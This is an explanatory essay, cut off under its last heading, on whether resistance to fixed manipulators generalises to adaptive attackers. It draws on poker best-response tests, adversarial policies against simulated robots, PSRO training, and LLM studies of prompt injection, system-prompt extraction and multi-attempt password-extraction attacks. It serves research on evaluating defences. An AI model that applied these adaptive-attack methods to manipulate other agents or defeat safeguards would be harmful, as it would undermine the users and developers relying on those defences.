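# Does resistance to a fixed set of manipulators carry over to adaptive ones?

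## What it means to resist a manipulator that adapts

AI agents now haggle over prices, read e-mail from strangers and play games against opponents on people's behalf. In each case, someone else can profit if the agent acts badly. Developers who want an agent to resist manipulation usually collect examples of it, such as scripted opponents, stored attack texts or a catalogue of persuasion tactics. They train the agent to withstand these examples, then test it on the same collection or a similar one. Such a test doesn't establish whether the agent would also resist an opponent who studies it and looks for whatever works on it. Researchers in game theory, computer security and machine learning have each run into this question.

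Suppose the developers of an agent that buys office chairs for a company write ten pressure tactics for a simulated seller, such as an offer that expires tonight, an invented rival buyer, a hard-luck story, or an insult. They train the agent until it pays an average of only £2 above a fair price of £100 across the ten scripts. This set-up is realistic, since *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested a trained buyer on scripted sellers who beg, insult or refuse to move. In use, the agent meets a seller who has never seen the scripts. She may quote a low price and add a delivery charge, claim that the buyer's own finance department has approved the order, or try something nobody has thought of. She learns a little about the agent from each refusal, and she can come back the next day under another name.

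The *defender* is the agent whose resistance is in question, and an *attacker* is anyone trying to make it act against its own or its user's interests. A *manipulator* is an attacker that can use only ordinary moves or messages. The ten scripts form a *fixed library*, a set of attackers that the developers chose in advance and that does not change in response to the defender. The seller is an *adaptive attacker* because she chooses her strategy after the developers have finished work on the defender, and she uses what she learns about it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) also includes effort in the definition. Its adaptive attacker alters the attack to counter one particular defence and uses considerable resources to do so, which rules out a generic attack program run on a small budget.

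### Average loss and worst-case loss

Two terms from game theory make the question precise. A *best response* is the strategy that wins the most against one fixed opponent. The *exploitability* of a strategy is how much more a best-responding opponent wins against it than against an optimal strategy.

In symbols, let π be the defender's policy (its rule for what to do in any situation), let a be an attacker's strategy, and let u(π, a) be the defender's expected payoff when the two meet. Assume a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. Such a game has a value v, the payoff that an optimal defender can guarantee itself. For a library of n strategies a₁, …, aₙ:

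- average score: A(π) = [u(π, a₁) + … + u(π, aₙ)] / n
- best response: b(π) = the strategy a, out of all possible strategies, that makes u(π, a) smallest
- exploitability: e(π) = v − u(π, b(π))

The last line is, in slightly different notation, the definition that Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) apply to poker in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*. The best response is chosen from everything an attacker could do, not just from the n strategies that the developers picked for the average.

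If no script ever gets the agent a bargain, an average overpayment of £2 across the library's ten scripts means that no single script can cost the company more than the £20 total. This limit is looser for a longer library: with a thousand scripts, the same average would leave room for one that costs £2,000. The average sets no upper limit on losses outside the library. The worst loss over all strategies is at least as large as the worst loss over the ten, which is at least as large as the average, so the average gives only a lower limit. An upper limit requires a further assumption, for instance that the agent will treat any new tactic much as it treated the most similar old one. That assumption may well hold for a new tactic picked at random, but a seller looking for an exception is searching for a tactic where it fails.

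### Rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example. A win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so the value of the game is 0. Suppose the library holds equal numbers of two opponents, "always rock" and "always scissors".

| Defender's policy | Against rock | Against scissors | Average over these two | Against paper | Average over all three | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
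| Always rock | 0 | +1 | +0.5 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always paper | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always scissors | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Each move one third of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rock two thirds, paper one third | +1/3 | +1/3 | +1/3 | −2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

"Always rock" scores best against the library and never loses to anyone in it, but an attacker who has watched it for a few rounds plays paper and wins every time. Uniform random play scores only 0 against the library, but no attacker can beat it on average.

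Completing the library by adding "always paper" with equal weight does not fix the average. Every policy now averages exactly 0, so the average still fails to separate "always rock" from the one policy that nobody can exploit, even though the library contains the opponent that always beats "always rock". Unequal weights make the problem worse. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) take three players who beat each other in a cycle and add a second copy of one of them. The player who beats the duplicated one then falsely appears to be the best. A library of attack texts in which forty entries reword one idea presumably has the same fault.

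One could instead keep the two-opponent library and judge each policy by its worst result. The best policy is then the one in the last row of the table, which gains 1/3 of a point per round against either opponent but loses 2/3 of a point per round to paper, which the library omits. Averaging over a complete library also fails, so the method needs both a complete library and worst-case scoring. It then selects uniform play, the only policy that does not lose to any of the three opponents. A complete library for rock-paper-scissors needs only three opponents, but nobody can write a complete library for haggling in English.

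The same gap between average and worst-case results appears in a larger library. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,000-round matches among 43 hand-written programs, most of them tournament entries from around 2000. RussRocker4 beat the field by an average of 172 points a match but lost 530 points to one opponent. The strongest program, Greenberg, did well on both measures, averaging 288 points and never losing by more than about 4.

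Lanctot and colleagues then trained new learning programs against each of the 43 separately. Averaged over the 43 targets, the most successful of these took 420 points a match from its target, while the most damaging opponent already in the library took 316. Even the library's maximum therefore understated what a purpose-built attacker could take by about a quarter. The true figure may be higher, since a trained attacker only approximates the best response.

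### Three kinds of generalisation

Papers on defences often report that a defence "generalises to unseen attacks". That phrase can describe three quite different tests.

The easiest test uses new samples of known tactics. *PP3D* (2025) describes a detector for web pages that trick visitors into harmful actions. Its developers left each of ten attack campaigns out of training in turn and tested the detector on it. The detector caught at least 99% of the pages each time, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The campaigns differed in appearance and in the fake software they offered, but several belonged to the same category. For the chair buyer, the equivalent is an eleventh wording of the expiring offer.

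In a harder test, someone writes scripts that use new kinds of tactics but doesn't see how the agent responds, so the manipulator is still fixed. Results on this test vary widely.

- *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) concerns a detector of attempts to extract a language model's hidden instructions. Trained with one of four attack families left out, it caught 99.98% of the missing family's prompts on average.
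- In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of intrusion detection, the rules caught 85% of the 16 attack types for which the developers had tuned them and 22% of the types that came later.
- A learning program that Lanctot and colleagues trained on 33 of their 43 rock-paper-scissors players won 120 to 130 points a match from the other ten. When training and test opponents were the same, it won 220.

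*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a test suite for groups of agents, also follows this second principle by placing trained agents among individuals they have never met. All of these tests are worth running, but even the 99.98% is weak evidence of how the detector would handle an attacker who sees it block a prompt and then rewrites the prompt, because the missing family was a stored set of prompts.

The title question is about the third test, in which an attacker optimises against this particular defender. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, explain why that is feasible. Once the defender's policy is frozen, the defender is just part of the attacker's surroundings, and finding a best response becomes an ordinary learning problem with a single learner. (In large games the result is an estimate.)

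Attackers found in this way tend to be specialized to their target. Johanson and colleagues built counter-strategies to several poker programs. The one aimed at a weak program called A60 won 2.17 small bets per hand from it but lost to all seven of the other programs they tried. Attacks on language models are also specialized, though less so. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, replayed successful attack sequences word for word in fresh sessions. The attacks worked in 67% of trials against the model they were found on and in 12% against other models. Attacks that worked on other models are therefore a poor substitute for an attack developed against the model being tested, and a low success rate may mean only that the attacks were tailored to other models.

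Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, also distinguish testing a defender against adversaries from other training runs from training new adversaries against it. They describe an earlier experiment in which a defender hardened against one trained adversary withstood that adversary but lost to a new one produced by the same procedure. Something similar happens with prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in a model's input to make it follow instructions other than those of its user or developer. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports defences that stopped nearly all of a stored set of attacks but let through up to 50% once the attacks were tuned to them. The 50% figure comes from 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so it does not estimate how often such attacks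 would succeed in general.

### Adapting between encounters and within a conversation

A scripted opponent can react at every turn and still belong to a fixed library, because its designers set its rule before the defender existed. One such rule is "If the buyer refuses the deadline, mention the rival buyer." Similarly, one of the rock-paper-scissors programs always plays the move that would have beaten its opponent's last one. An adaptive attacker, as the term is used here, chooses the rule itself based on the defender.

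Online learning theory, which studies repeated decisions against an opponent, uses "adaptive" a little differently. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, call an adversary oblivious if the loss it imposes in a round depends only on the player's current action, and adaptive if that loss may depend on everything the player has done so far. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) gives the weather as an example of an oblivious adversary and competitors in the stock market as an example of an adaptive one.

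Arora and colleagues prove that for any learning method there is an adaptive adversary that notes the learner's first move and punishes it from then on. The learner's expected loss then exceeds that of the best single action by an amount that grows in proportion to the length of play. Performance guarantees are possible again if the adversary's memory is limited. They also object to the usual way of scoring learners, which compares the learner's loss with what another action would have lost against the same sequence of opposing moves, even though the opponent would have reacted to that other action. Testing a new defender on a recorded manipulation has the same weakness, because the recorded moves don't change in response to the defender.

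*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) formalizes adaptation between encounters. The adversary chooses its policy for each episode based on the learner's last few policies. If the learner's policy stops changing, the adversary soon settles on a single response. A deployed model that does not learn from its conversations is roughly like a learner whose policy has stopped changing.

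Jain and colleagues measured how much adaptation matters for language models. In their benchmark, an attacking model gets up to 15 attempts at a task, such as extracting a password, and only the attacker remembers earlier attempts. With Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as defenders, the attacker succeeded in 0 to 1% of contests on the first attempt and in 7.9 to 16.8% within 15 attempts. To test whether extra attempts alone explained the rise, they ran a control on three scenarios, giving all attackers 15 attempts. Attackers with access to their own history succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, and those without it succeeded in none of 36. The sample is small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

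Memory also helps the defender. When the defender could see the earlier rounds too, the manipulator succeeded in 17 of 54 contests, down from 31 of 54. A model that sees pressure build within one conversation has evidence that a model seeing each attempt in isolation lacks, so a good result in the first setting may not hold in the second.

### What would count as a yes or a no

A fair test trains the defender on a library of fixed manipulators, freezes the defender, and then lets a new attacker optimise against it. The obvious baseline is what the same attacker achieves against the defender before training, with the same *attack budget* (the queries, computation, attempts or human hours it may use). Resistance carries over if the attacker, after a serious search, gains little more than the library tactics did, but not if it gains most of what it could from the untrained defender with similar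 effort.

Many real results will fall in between, where the attacker still wins but has to work harder. For the company buying chairs, an agent that gives way on the third attempt is a much bigger problem than one that gives way on the ten-thousandth. Exploitability alone does not measure this difference. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one obscure losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. In *Using Response Functions to Measure Strategy Strength*, Davis, Burch and Bowling (2014) propose testing against a range of opponents, from a static one to a full best response, to see how hard a weakness is to find.

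The defender must also still do its job. An agent that rejects every offer can't be overcharged, but it is useless because it never makes a deal. Uniform play in rock-paper-scissors has a milder form of this problem, since it only breaks even on average, even against an opponent who always plays rock. Trade is not strictly zero-sum, because buyer and seller can both gain from a deal, so outside games like poker the exact definition of exploitability serves more as a guide than as something to compute.

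It is easier to show that a defender is open to manipulation than to show that it isn't. One reliable attack proves that it is, whereas a failed attack shows only that this attacker failed on this budget. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the most an experiment can do for a defence is to try hard to break it and fail. The exception is a game small enough for someone to compute the attacker's best response exactly.

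## Poker programs: tournament results against best-response tests

Poker researchers have measured the same programs in two ways, by their results against a fixed set of opponents and by their losses to an opponent built to beat them. The two measures gave very different results. Most of the evidence comes from heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game. Each player holds two private cards, and five public cards appear over four rounds of betting. A player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise by any amount up to the chips they have left. Before the betting starts, one player puts in a compulsory bet called the big blind and the other puts in half as much.

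Results are usually given in milliblinds, or thousandths of a big blind. A player who folds every hand loses 1,000 milliblinds in one seat and 500 in the other, an average of 750 per hand. Professionals consider 50 per hand a sizeable winning margin.

### The annual competition

From 2006 until 2018, poker programs played long matches against each other in the Annual Computer Poker Competition. No-limit hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, so nobody could compute a program's exploitability, and the rankings were the main evidence of quality. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) gives the results for the top three no-limit programs of 2016. Baby Tartanian8, from Carnegie Mellon University, came first. Slumbot lost to it by 12 milliblinds per hand, and Act1 lost to the other two by an average of 17. Every match among the three had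 a margin below 24. Margins this small would be expected from three nearly optimal programs, but also from three programs with serious flaws that none of them was built to exploit.

All three programs had the same basic design. Their developers first made a smaller version of the game by grouping private hands of similar strength and potential and allowing only a few bet sizes, usually fractions of the pot. They then approximately solved this smaller game, mostly with variants of an algorithm called counterfactual regret minimization. The algorithm plays against itself repeatedly. At each decision point, it keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than its actual play, and it shifts towards the actions with high totals. Its average strategy approaches a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. In a real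 match, the program looks up the group that contains its cards, treats the opponent's bet as the most similar bet in the smaller game, and plays the stored strategy.

These programs therefore trained against an opponent that adapted to them, unlike the manipulators in a fixed library. But that opponent could use only the bet sizes in the smaller game and couldn't tell apart two hands in the same group, limits a real attacker doesn't have.

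### Exact tests in limit hold'em

Researchers could first check the effect of this handicap in limit hold'em, which has fixed bet sizes and only about 10¹⁴ decision points. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) found a way to compute an exact best response in 76 processor-days, or just over a day on 72 processors. They organised the calculation around the information both players can see, so they could reuse each query to the defender's strategy for all the hands the attacker might hold.

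Best-response tests measured the exploitability of seven programs from the 2010 competition. Rockhopper, the top-ranked program, beat three of the others by only 1, 3 and 7 milliblinds per hand. It was more exploitable than all three, scoring 300 compared with their 141, 135 and 237.

Johanson and colleagues also tracked exploitability while the equilibrium algorithm ran. It kept falling in the smaller game, but in the real game it fell quickly at first and then slowly rose, which they describe as a form of overfitting. Beyond a certain point, more training against the handicapped opponent made the program more exploitable by an opponent without the handicap. Finer card groupings helped, and the University of Alberta's entries became steadily less exploitable over four years. The researchers doubted that an opponent who didn't know a program's full strategy in advance could win as much as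 the exact best response does.

### How local best response works

In no-limit hold'em, where the exact calculation is out of reach, Lisý and Bowling proposed a cheap substitute called *local best response*. The attacker never sees the defender's cards, but it can ask the defending program how likely it would be to take each action with any given hand. On each turn the attacker does the following:

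1. It updates its estimate of the defender's hand. At the start, all pairs of cards that the attacker doesn't hold are equally likely. After each action by the defender, the attacker multiplies the probability of every hand by the chance that the defender would have acted that way with it, then rescales the results to sum to 1. This is Bayes' rule, and it gives exact probabilities.
2. It works out the value of calling. Let P be the chips in the pot, c the chips needed to call, and w the attacker's chance of having the better hand once all the public cards are out. Calling is worth wP − (1 − w)c.
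3. It works out the value of each bet it is considering. For a bet of a chips on top of the call, let f be the chance that the defender folds, and w′ the attacker's chance of winning against the hands that don't fold. The bet is worth fP + (1 − f)[w′(P + a) − (1 − w′)(c + a)].
4. It takes the most valuable action, or folds if none is worth more than zero.

Steps 2 and 3 look only one action ahead. They assume both players will check (decline to bet) or call for the rest of the hand.

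Suppose there are 100 chips in the pot in the last round, the attacker has a hopeless hand, and the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. The defender checks with 20% of its strong hands and 80% of its weak ones, so after a check the attacker puts the chance of a weak hand at 80%. If the defender folds three quarters of its weak hands to a 100-chip bet and never folds a strong one, it will fold 60% of the time. Bluffing is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 chips on average, while checking is worth nothing. The bluff is profitable because the check reveals that the defender's hand is probably weak. If the defender checked equally often with both kinds of hand, the same bluff would lose 25 chips on average.

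To score a program, the researchers play many hands between it and this attacker and average the attacker's winnings. The average is a lower bound on exploitability because the attacker plays a legal poker strategy, which by definition can't win more in expectation than the best response. Its crude assumption about future betting can lead it to choose badly, but can't inflate its expected winnings. (Any finite set of hands still leaves some sampling error.)

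The bound from local best response can be far too low, though. Against a program that always calls, the exact best response wins about 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response won 34 when it could bet in every round, because it went all-in as soon as it was the favourite. When Lisý and Bowling made it wait until the third round to bet, it won 49.

### What the attacker won

Lisý and Bowling tested Slumbot, Act1, two older University of Alberta programs called Hyperborean, and a special program they named Full Cards.

 

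Full Cards does not group hands, but it is limited to four actions: fold, call, a bet the size of the pot, and all-in. It also plays with 100 big blinds in chips, while the others play with 200. The table gives the attacker's winnings in milliblinds per hand, with 95% margins of error between 37 and 163.

| Attacker's options | Rounds in which it uses them | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 | Full Cards |
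|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call | All four | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Fold, call, pot-sized bet, all-in | Last two | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| Only bet sizes in the defender's smaller game | Last two | 4,743 | 4,789 | – | – | −536 |
| 56 bet sizes | All four | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| 56 bet sizes | Last two | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

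All four programs that group cards lost more than 3 big blinds per hand in at least one setting. That is over four times the loss from folding every hand, and more than a hundred times the largest margin among the top three in 2016. Baby Tartanian8 is missing because its developers could not support the test before the paper's deadline. Lisý and Bowling expected it to be highly exploitable too, since its strategy had been simplified to fit the competition's disk limit.

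In the third row, the attacker uses only bet sizes from the defender's smaller game, so the defender has nothing to translate and its losses must come from the way it groups cards. Hyperborean 2014 lost as much in this setting as it did against all 56 bet sizes. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) instead attributes the weakness of such programs to bet translation. That explanation fits Full Cards, which beat the attacker comfortably when the bet sizes were familiar but lost 2,403 milliblinds per hand when they were not. A translation method that randomises between similar bets reduced the loss only to 1,981. Either simplification was enough to make a program highly exploitable, but grouping cards caused most of the competition programs' losses.

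The result also depended heavily on the attacker's settings. With 56 bet sizes in every round, it won 763 from Slumbot, about what Slumbot would have lost by folding every hand. Making the attacker check or call through the first two rounds raised this to 3,763, because the pot was larger and the attacker knew more by the time it started betting. Testing only the first setting would have missed most of the weakness.

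### Learning the best response

Local best response relies on a rule of thumb about poker betting. Timbers and colleagues replaced it with a method that can learn to attack programs in other games. Their attacker simulates many continuations from its current position. In each, it draws the defender's hidden cards from the exact Bayes probabilities and uses the frozen defender's policy to choose the defender's moves. It chooses its own moves by balancing those that have done well so far against those it has rarely tried. A neural network estimates the outcome where a simulation stops, and the results of complete games train the network. The attacker's score is called *approximate exploitability* and is again a lower bound.

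Timbers and colleagues first checked the method on games small enough for an exact answer. Against defenders that had run an equilibrium algorithm for only ten rounds, the learned attacker achieved 95% to 99.9% of the exact value. It was less impressive in full no-limit hold'em, where knowledge of poker still gave local best response, a simpler attacker, a large advantage. They report that the learned attacker won 1,259 milliblinds per hand from a reconstruction of Slumbot. This was more than local best response won without the waiting rule, but less than a third of the 4,020 it won with the rule.

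The learned attacker also worked in Go, where local best response has no obvious equivalent. The defenders were two versions of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns by self-play. The stronger version won about 77% of the games between them, but it lost about 40% of its games to the attacker, while the weaker version lost 20%. The researchers then trained the attacker in stages, starting against an AlphaZero that ran one simulation per move and working up to the full 800. The attacker's win rate rose to around 90%, so the earlier figures were partly a result of its poor training.

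Trained attackers have since become fairly common. *OpenHoldem* (2020), a set of poker benchmarks, includes one alongside local best response. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, whose developers trained new opponents against successive versions of it and found that later versions were harder to exploit. In *ApproxED*, Martin and Sandholm (2023) use the attacker during training. They train a strategy to reduce its exploitability while training its best responses to increase it.

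### Cepheus and DeepStack

The flaws in the competition programs came from the simplified game used to compute their strategies. In 2015 a team centred on the University of Alberta presented Cepheus, a limit hold'em program whose strategy they computed on the full game with a faster variant of counterfactual regret minimization. The computation took 900 processor-years, and the strategy fills 11 terabytes. Its exploitability is just under 1 milliblind per hand, compared with 135 for the best of the 2010 programs that Johanson and colleagues tested. Even a perfect opponent who played Cepheus for 12 hours a day over 70 years would have about a one-in-twenty chance of finishing behind. The team therefore called the game "essentially" solved. An exact best-response calculation confirms that Cepheus resists every possible adaptive attacker.

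No-limit hold'em is too large for this approach. DeepStack (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) does not store a complete strategy. It works out a new one from the actual cards and bets each time it must act, so it never has to translate an opponent's bet into a more familiar one. It tracks how much the opponent could expect to earn with each possible hand and looks for a strategy that holds the opponent to no more than those amounts. It searches only a few moves ahead and uses neural networks to estimate the value of later play. The networks learned from millions of randomly generated poker situations, including ones that sensible players would seldom reach.

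The researchers proved that exploitability stays below k₁ε + k₂/√T, where ε is an upper limit on the networks' error, T is the number of rounds of computation, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. The guarantee does not cover DeepStack as it actually plays, because the program considers only a few bet sizes so that it can act within seconds. After an adjustment for luck, DeepStack beat 33 professionals by 486 milliblinds per hand over 44,852 hands. Local best response lost to it by more than 350 milliblinds per hand in all four settings they tried.

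That is far better than losing 3,000, but it doesn't show that DeepStack's exploitability is close to zero. Local best response also lost 536 to Full Cards in a setting where the exact best response would have won 90. Moravčík and colleagues conclude only that finding DeepStack's flaws would take a more sophisticated search. A later program, ReBeL, beat local best response by 881 milliblinds per hand, according to *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020), but that doesn't show that its exploitability is close to zero either.

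### Language models at the poker table

Recent tests of language models again rank players by their results against a fixed opponent. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, had models play 5,000 hands each against a program that stays close to equilibrium. The best model, GPT-5.3, lost 160 milliblinds per hand, while GPT-4 lost 1,362. Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, then gave GPT-5.5 a library of advice written by expert players, and it lost 57 milliblinds per hand to the same opponent.

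This is progress in poker skill, but it is little evidence of resistance to exploitation. The benchmark's opponent doesn't adjust to the player it faces, so it punishes outright bad moves but not choosing among reasonable moves with the wrong frequencies. Similarly, someone who plays rock, paper and scissors equally often only breaks even against a player who always picks rock. Provost and colleagues think the models are probably highly exploitable for this reason. GPT-5.3, for instance, reraises an opening raise only with one of the very best hands, so an observant opponent would know when to fold. They leave testing against an opponent that models the player to future work.

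### Why the route through equilibrium is hard to copy

Cepheus is secure against opponents it has never played because two-player hold'em is a zero-sum game. In such a game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the value of the game against any opponent, even one who has read the whole strategy. Cepheus's designers therefore don't have to predict what attackers will try.

Bargaining is not zero-sum, so an equilibrium strategy offers no such guarantee. Neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, but the equilibrium does not limit how much one side loses if the other does something unexpected. Martin and Sandholm's measure of exploitability, which adds up what each player could gain by switching strategies, also applies to these games, but a low score does not protect any particular player from such losses. If the developers of the chair-buying agent maximised its worst-case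 result instead, they might get the agent that never makes a deal.

Equilibrium computation also needs a full description of the game. The rules of hold'em specify every legal move, the odds of every card and the payoff of every outcome. Full Cards shows how much a program can lose when its description is incomplete, even though the bets missing from its description differed from the included ones only in size. Nobody can list all the messages a seller might send, and sorting them into types such as flattery or false urgency would be a far coarser simplification than any card grouping.

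Hidden information is a further obstacle. A poker opponent has one of 1,326 possible hands, few enough for a program to track the probability of each. Timbers and colleagues restrict their method to games where such a list fits in memory, and a list of everything a seller might know or intend would not fit. Scoring is also harder. Poker winnings can be counted in chips, but someone has to judge whether an agent that paid £110 for a chair was tricked or paid a fair premium for quick delivery.

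Attacking a fixed defender is much less demanding than computing an equilibrium. An attacker can learn from repeated encounters as long as it has some way to score them. Timbers and colleagues note that this is possible even when the defender reveals only its actions, since the attacker can query it repeatedly or train a model to imitate it. Outside poker, an attacker can therefore often search for a defender's weaknesses even when nobody can compute a strategy that has none.

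## Simulated robots, laser tag and StarCraft: training against many opponents

The poker attackers relied on knowing how likely the defender was to take each action with each possible hand. The attackers in *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) needed much less information. They were trained against simulated robots with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to reward. They could only move their own bodies, and could not look inside the defender or tamper with its sensors.

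The defenders came from an earlier project, which had trained them in pairs by *self-play*, in this case against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents. Training lasted 680 to 1,360 million timesteps. At each timestep, a robot chooses how to move its joints. Gleave and colleagues froze each defender and trained an attacker against it for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% as long, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. A strategy trained this way to beat one particular frozen agent is called an *adversarial policy*.

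### Winning by falling over

In one of the games, a runner has to reach a finish line and a blocker has to stop it. An ordinary blocker, trained by self-play, won 47% of games against the runner. The attacker, playing as the blocker, won 86% without ever standing up. It collapsed into a contorted position on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched, though it could have gone past.

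To find out why, the researchers blindfolded the runner by replacing its view of the opponent's position with a constant. The blindfolded runner did worse against the ordinary blocker, which now won 78% of games, but it beat the attacker 99% of the time. The attack therefore depended on the runner seeing the attacker's position. A blocker that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so strange behavior alone was not enough, and the attacker had found particular positions that made this runner fail.

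The method did not always work so well. In a sumo game between humanoid robots, a robot that falls over loses at once, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One defender fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games. The attacker won only 62% and 45% of games against two other defenders, less than ordinary opponents did. It also did poorly in sumo between four-legged robots, where 15 numbers describe the attacker's joint positions, compared with 24 for humanoids. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a defender is easier to attack when the attacker controls more of what the defender observes. If that holds more widely, agents that read free text could be easy to attack, because the other side controls every word of its message.

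The obvious remedy is *adversarial training*, or training the defender against the attack. Further training against the attacker cut the runner's losses to it from 87% of games to about 10%, but the runner could no longer play well against the ordinary blocker. Training against a mixture of the two opponents gave similar protection with less harm to ordinary play, as the ordinary blocker's share of wins rose from 48% to 57%. The researchers then froze the retrained runners and repeated the attack from the beginning. The new attackers won at least as often as the first one had, and they also beat the original runner.

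After the retraining, the attackers won by lying down where the runner would trip over them, rather than by confusing it from a distance. Gleave and colleagues took this as a sign that the defence had blocked one kind of attack, and proposed extending it by continually adding new opponents to a pool.

### Agents that depend on their training partners

There was already evidence that agents can become too used to whoever they train with. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues measured this in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), using laser tag, a grid game in which two players score by hitting each other with a beam of light. Each player sees 17 squares ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind.

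The researchers repeated the same training several times, changing only the random numbers used to start it. Each run produced a pair of agents. They then matched the first player from one run with the second player from another. Let D be the average score of pairs that had trained together and O the average score of pairs that had not, adding both players' points in each case. The proportional loss from meeting a stranger is

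R = (D − O) / D

Lanctot and colleagues found that laser tag players scored lower against opponents they hadn't trained with, even when those opponents had learned by the same method on the same map. They call this effect *joint-policy correlation*. On a small map, the average score fell from 30.44 with training partners to 20.03 with strangers, a drop of 34%. On a larger map where the players saw less of the game, it fell from 20.15 to 5.71, a drop of 72%. In a simpler game of collecting apples, where the players hardly need to react to each other, the drop was only 0.3%.

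The unfamiliar opponents had not been trained to beat the agents they met. An agent that loses 72% of its score under these conditions would presumably do worse against an opponent trained to beat it.

### Adding one best response at a time

The same paper offers a systematic way to widen the range of training opponents, called *policy-space response oracles* or PSRO. Each side keeps a growing set of strategies, and the method repeats four steps:

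1. Play every strategy on one side against every strategy on the other, and record the average results in a table.
2. Use the table to choose a mixture for each side, that is, a probability for each strategy in its set.
3. Freeze the mixtures. For each side, use reinforcement learning to train a new strategy that does as well as possible against the other side's mixture.
4. Add the new strategies to the sets and return to step 1.

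Step 2 can use several rules. One is to find an equilibrium of the table, which makes the procedure an older method called double oracle. In rock-paper-scissors, where the whole procedure can be followed by hand, both sides start with "always rock". The last column shows what a best response earns against the mixture.

| Round | Strategies in the set | Equilibrium mixture | Best response | Points per game |
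|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Nothing does better than break even | 0 |

In round 2 the mixture leaves rock out, because paper beats rock and draws with itself. In round 3 no new strategy gains anything, so the procedure stops. Exploitability stays at 1 for two rounds and then drops to 0, so a developer who stopped at two strategies would have had a defender as easy to beat as the first.

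The choice of mixture also matters, because if each new strategy trains only against the latest one, the procedure cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without settling. The safe defender at the end of the table is the whole mixture, not any single strategy in it.

In a game with finitely many strategies, double oracle always reaches an equilibrium if each best response is exact, but it may have to list every strategy first, as it does here. In larger games, the procedure may also stop before reaching an equilibrium because reinforcement learning failed to find a better response.

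Lanctot and colleagues tested a faster version that trains a fixed number of levels in parallel, each responding to the levels below. With ten levels, the loss from facing unfamiliar opponents in laser tag fell from 34% to 5.5% on the small map and from 72% to 15% on the larger one. The first few levels produced most of the improvement on the larger map, where the loss was 25% with three levels and 16% with five.

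The results were less clear in a poker game whose six-card deck makes it small enough to measure exploitability. PSRO and its faster version won more from a set of fixed opponents than neural fictitious self-play, which learns an average of its own past strategies, but they ended up more exploitable. As with the competition programs in no-limit hold'em, the ranking against fixed opponents was a poor guide to the ranking against a best response.

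### One adversary or several

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) studied a simpler version of the question in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, with robots that hop, run or walk alone. The adversary is a program that adds disturbances to the robot's motor commands, up to a quarter as strong as the commands. In their example, a robot walks east in a side wind. If it trains against a single adversary whose wind always blows from the north, it learns to lean north and may fall over when the wind drops or turns. A population of adversaries can include wind from both directions, so the robot has to learn a walk that copes with either.

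The researchers trained robots against one adversary or several, then swapped in adversaries from other training runs. Robots trained against one adversary did well against their own and very badly against the others. Robots trained against three held up against all of them. The researchers note that this second group may have faced weaker adversaries. They consider this unlikely, because those robots also coped better with changes in friction that no adversary could have produced. The hopping robot, for example, scored 472 on such tests with no adversary in training, 913 with one and 1,598 with three.

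With five adversaries the score was 1,565, and scores roughly declined as more were added, up to the maximum of eleven. But Vinitsky and colleagues kept the total amount of training constant, so each additional adversary left less training for the others. Their results therefore can't separate the effect of more opponents from the effect of worse-trained ones. The adversaries they swapped in had also learned to disturb other robots, so the experiment tests resistance to unfamiliar opponents, as the laser tag experiment did. It is a harsher test, though, because these opponents had been trained to be disruptive.

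### New attackers against larger populations

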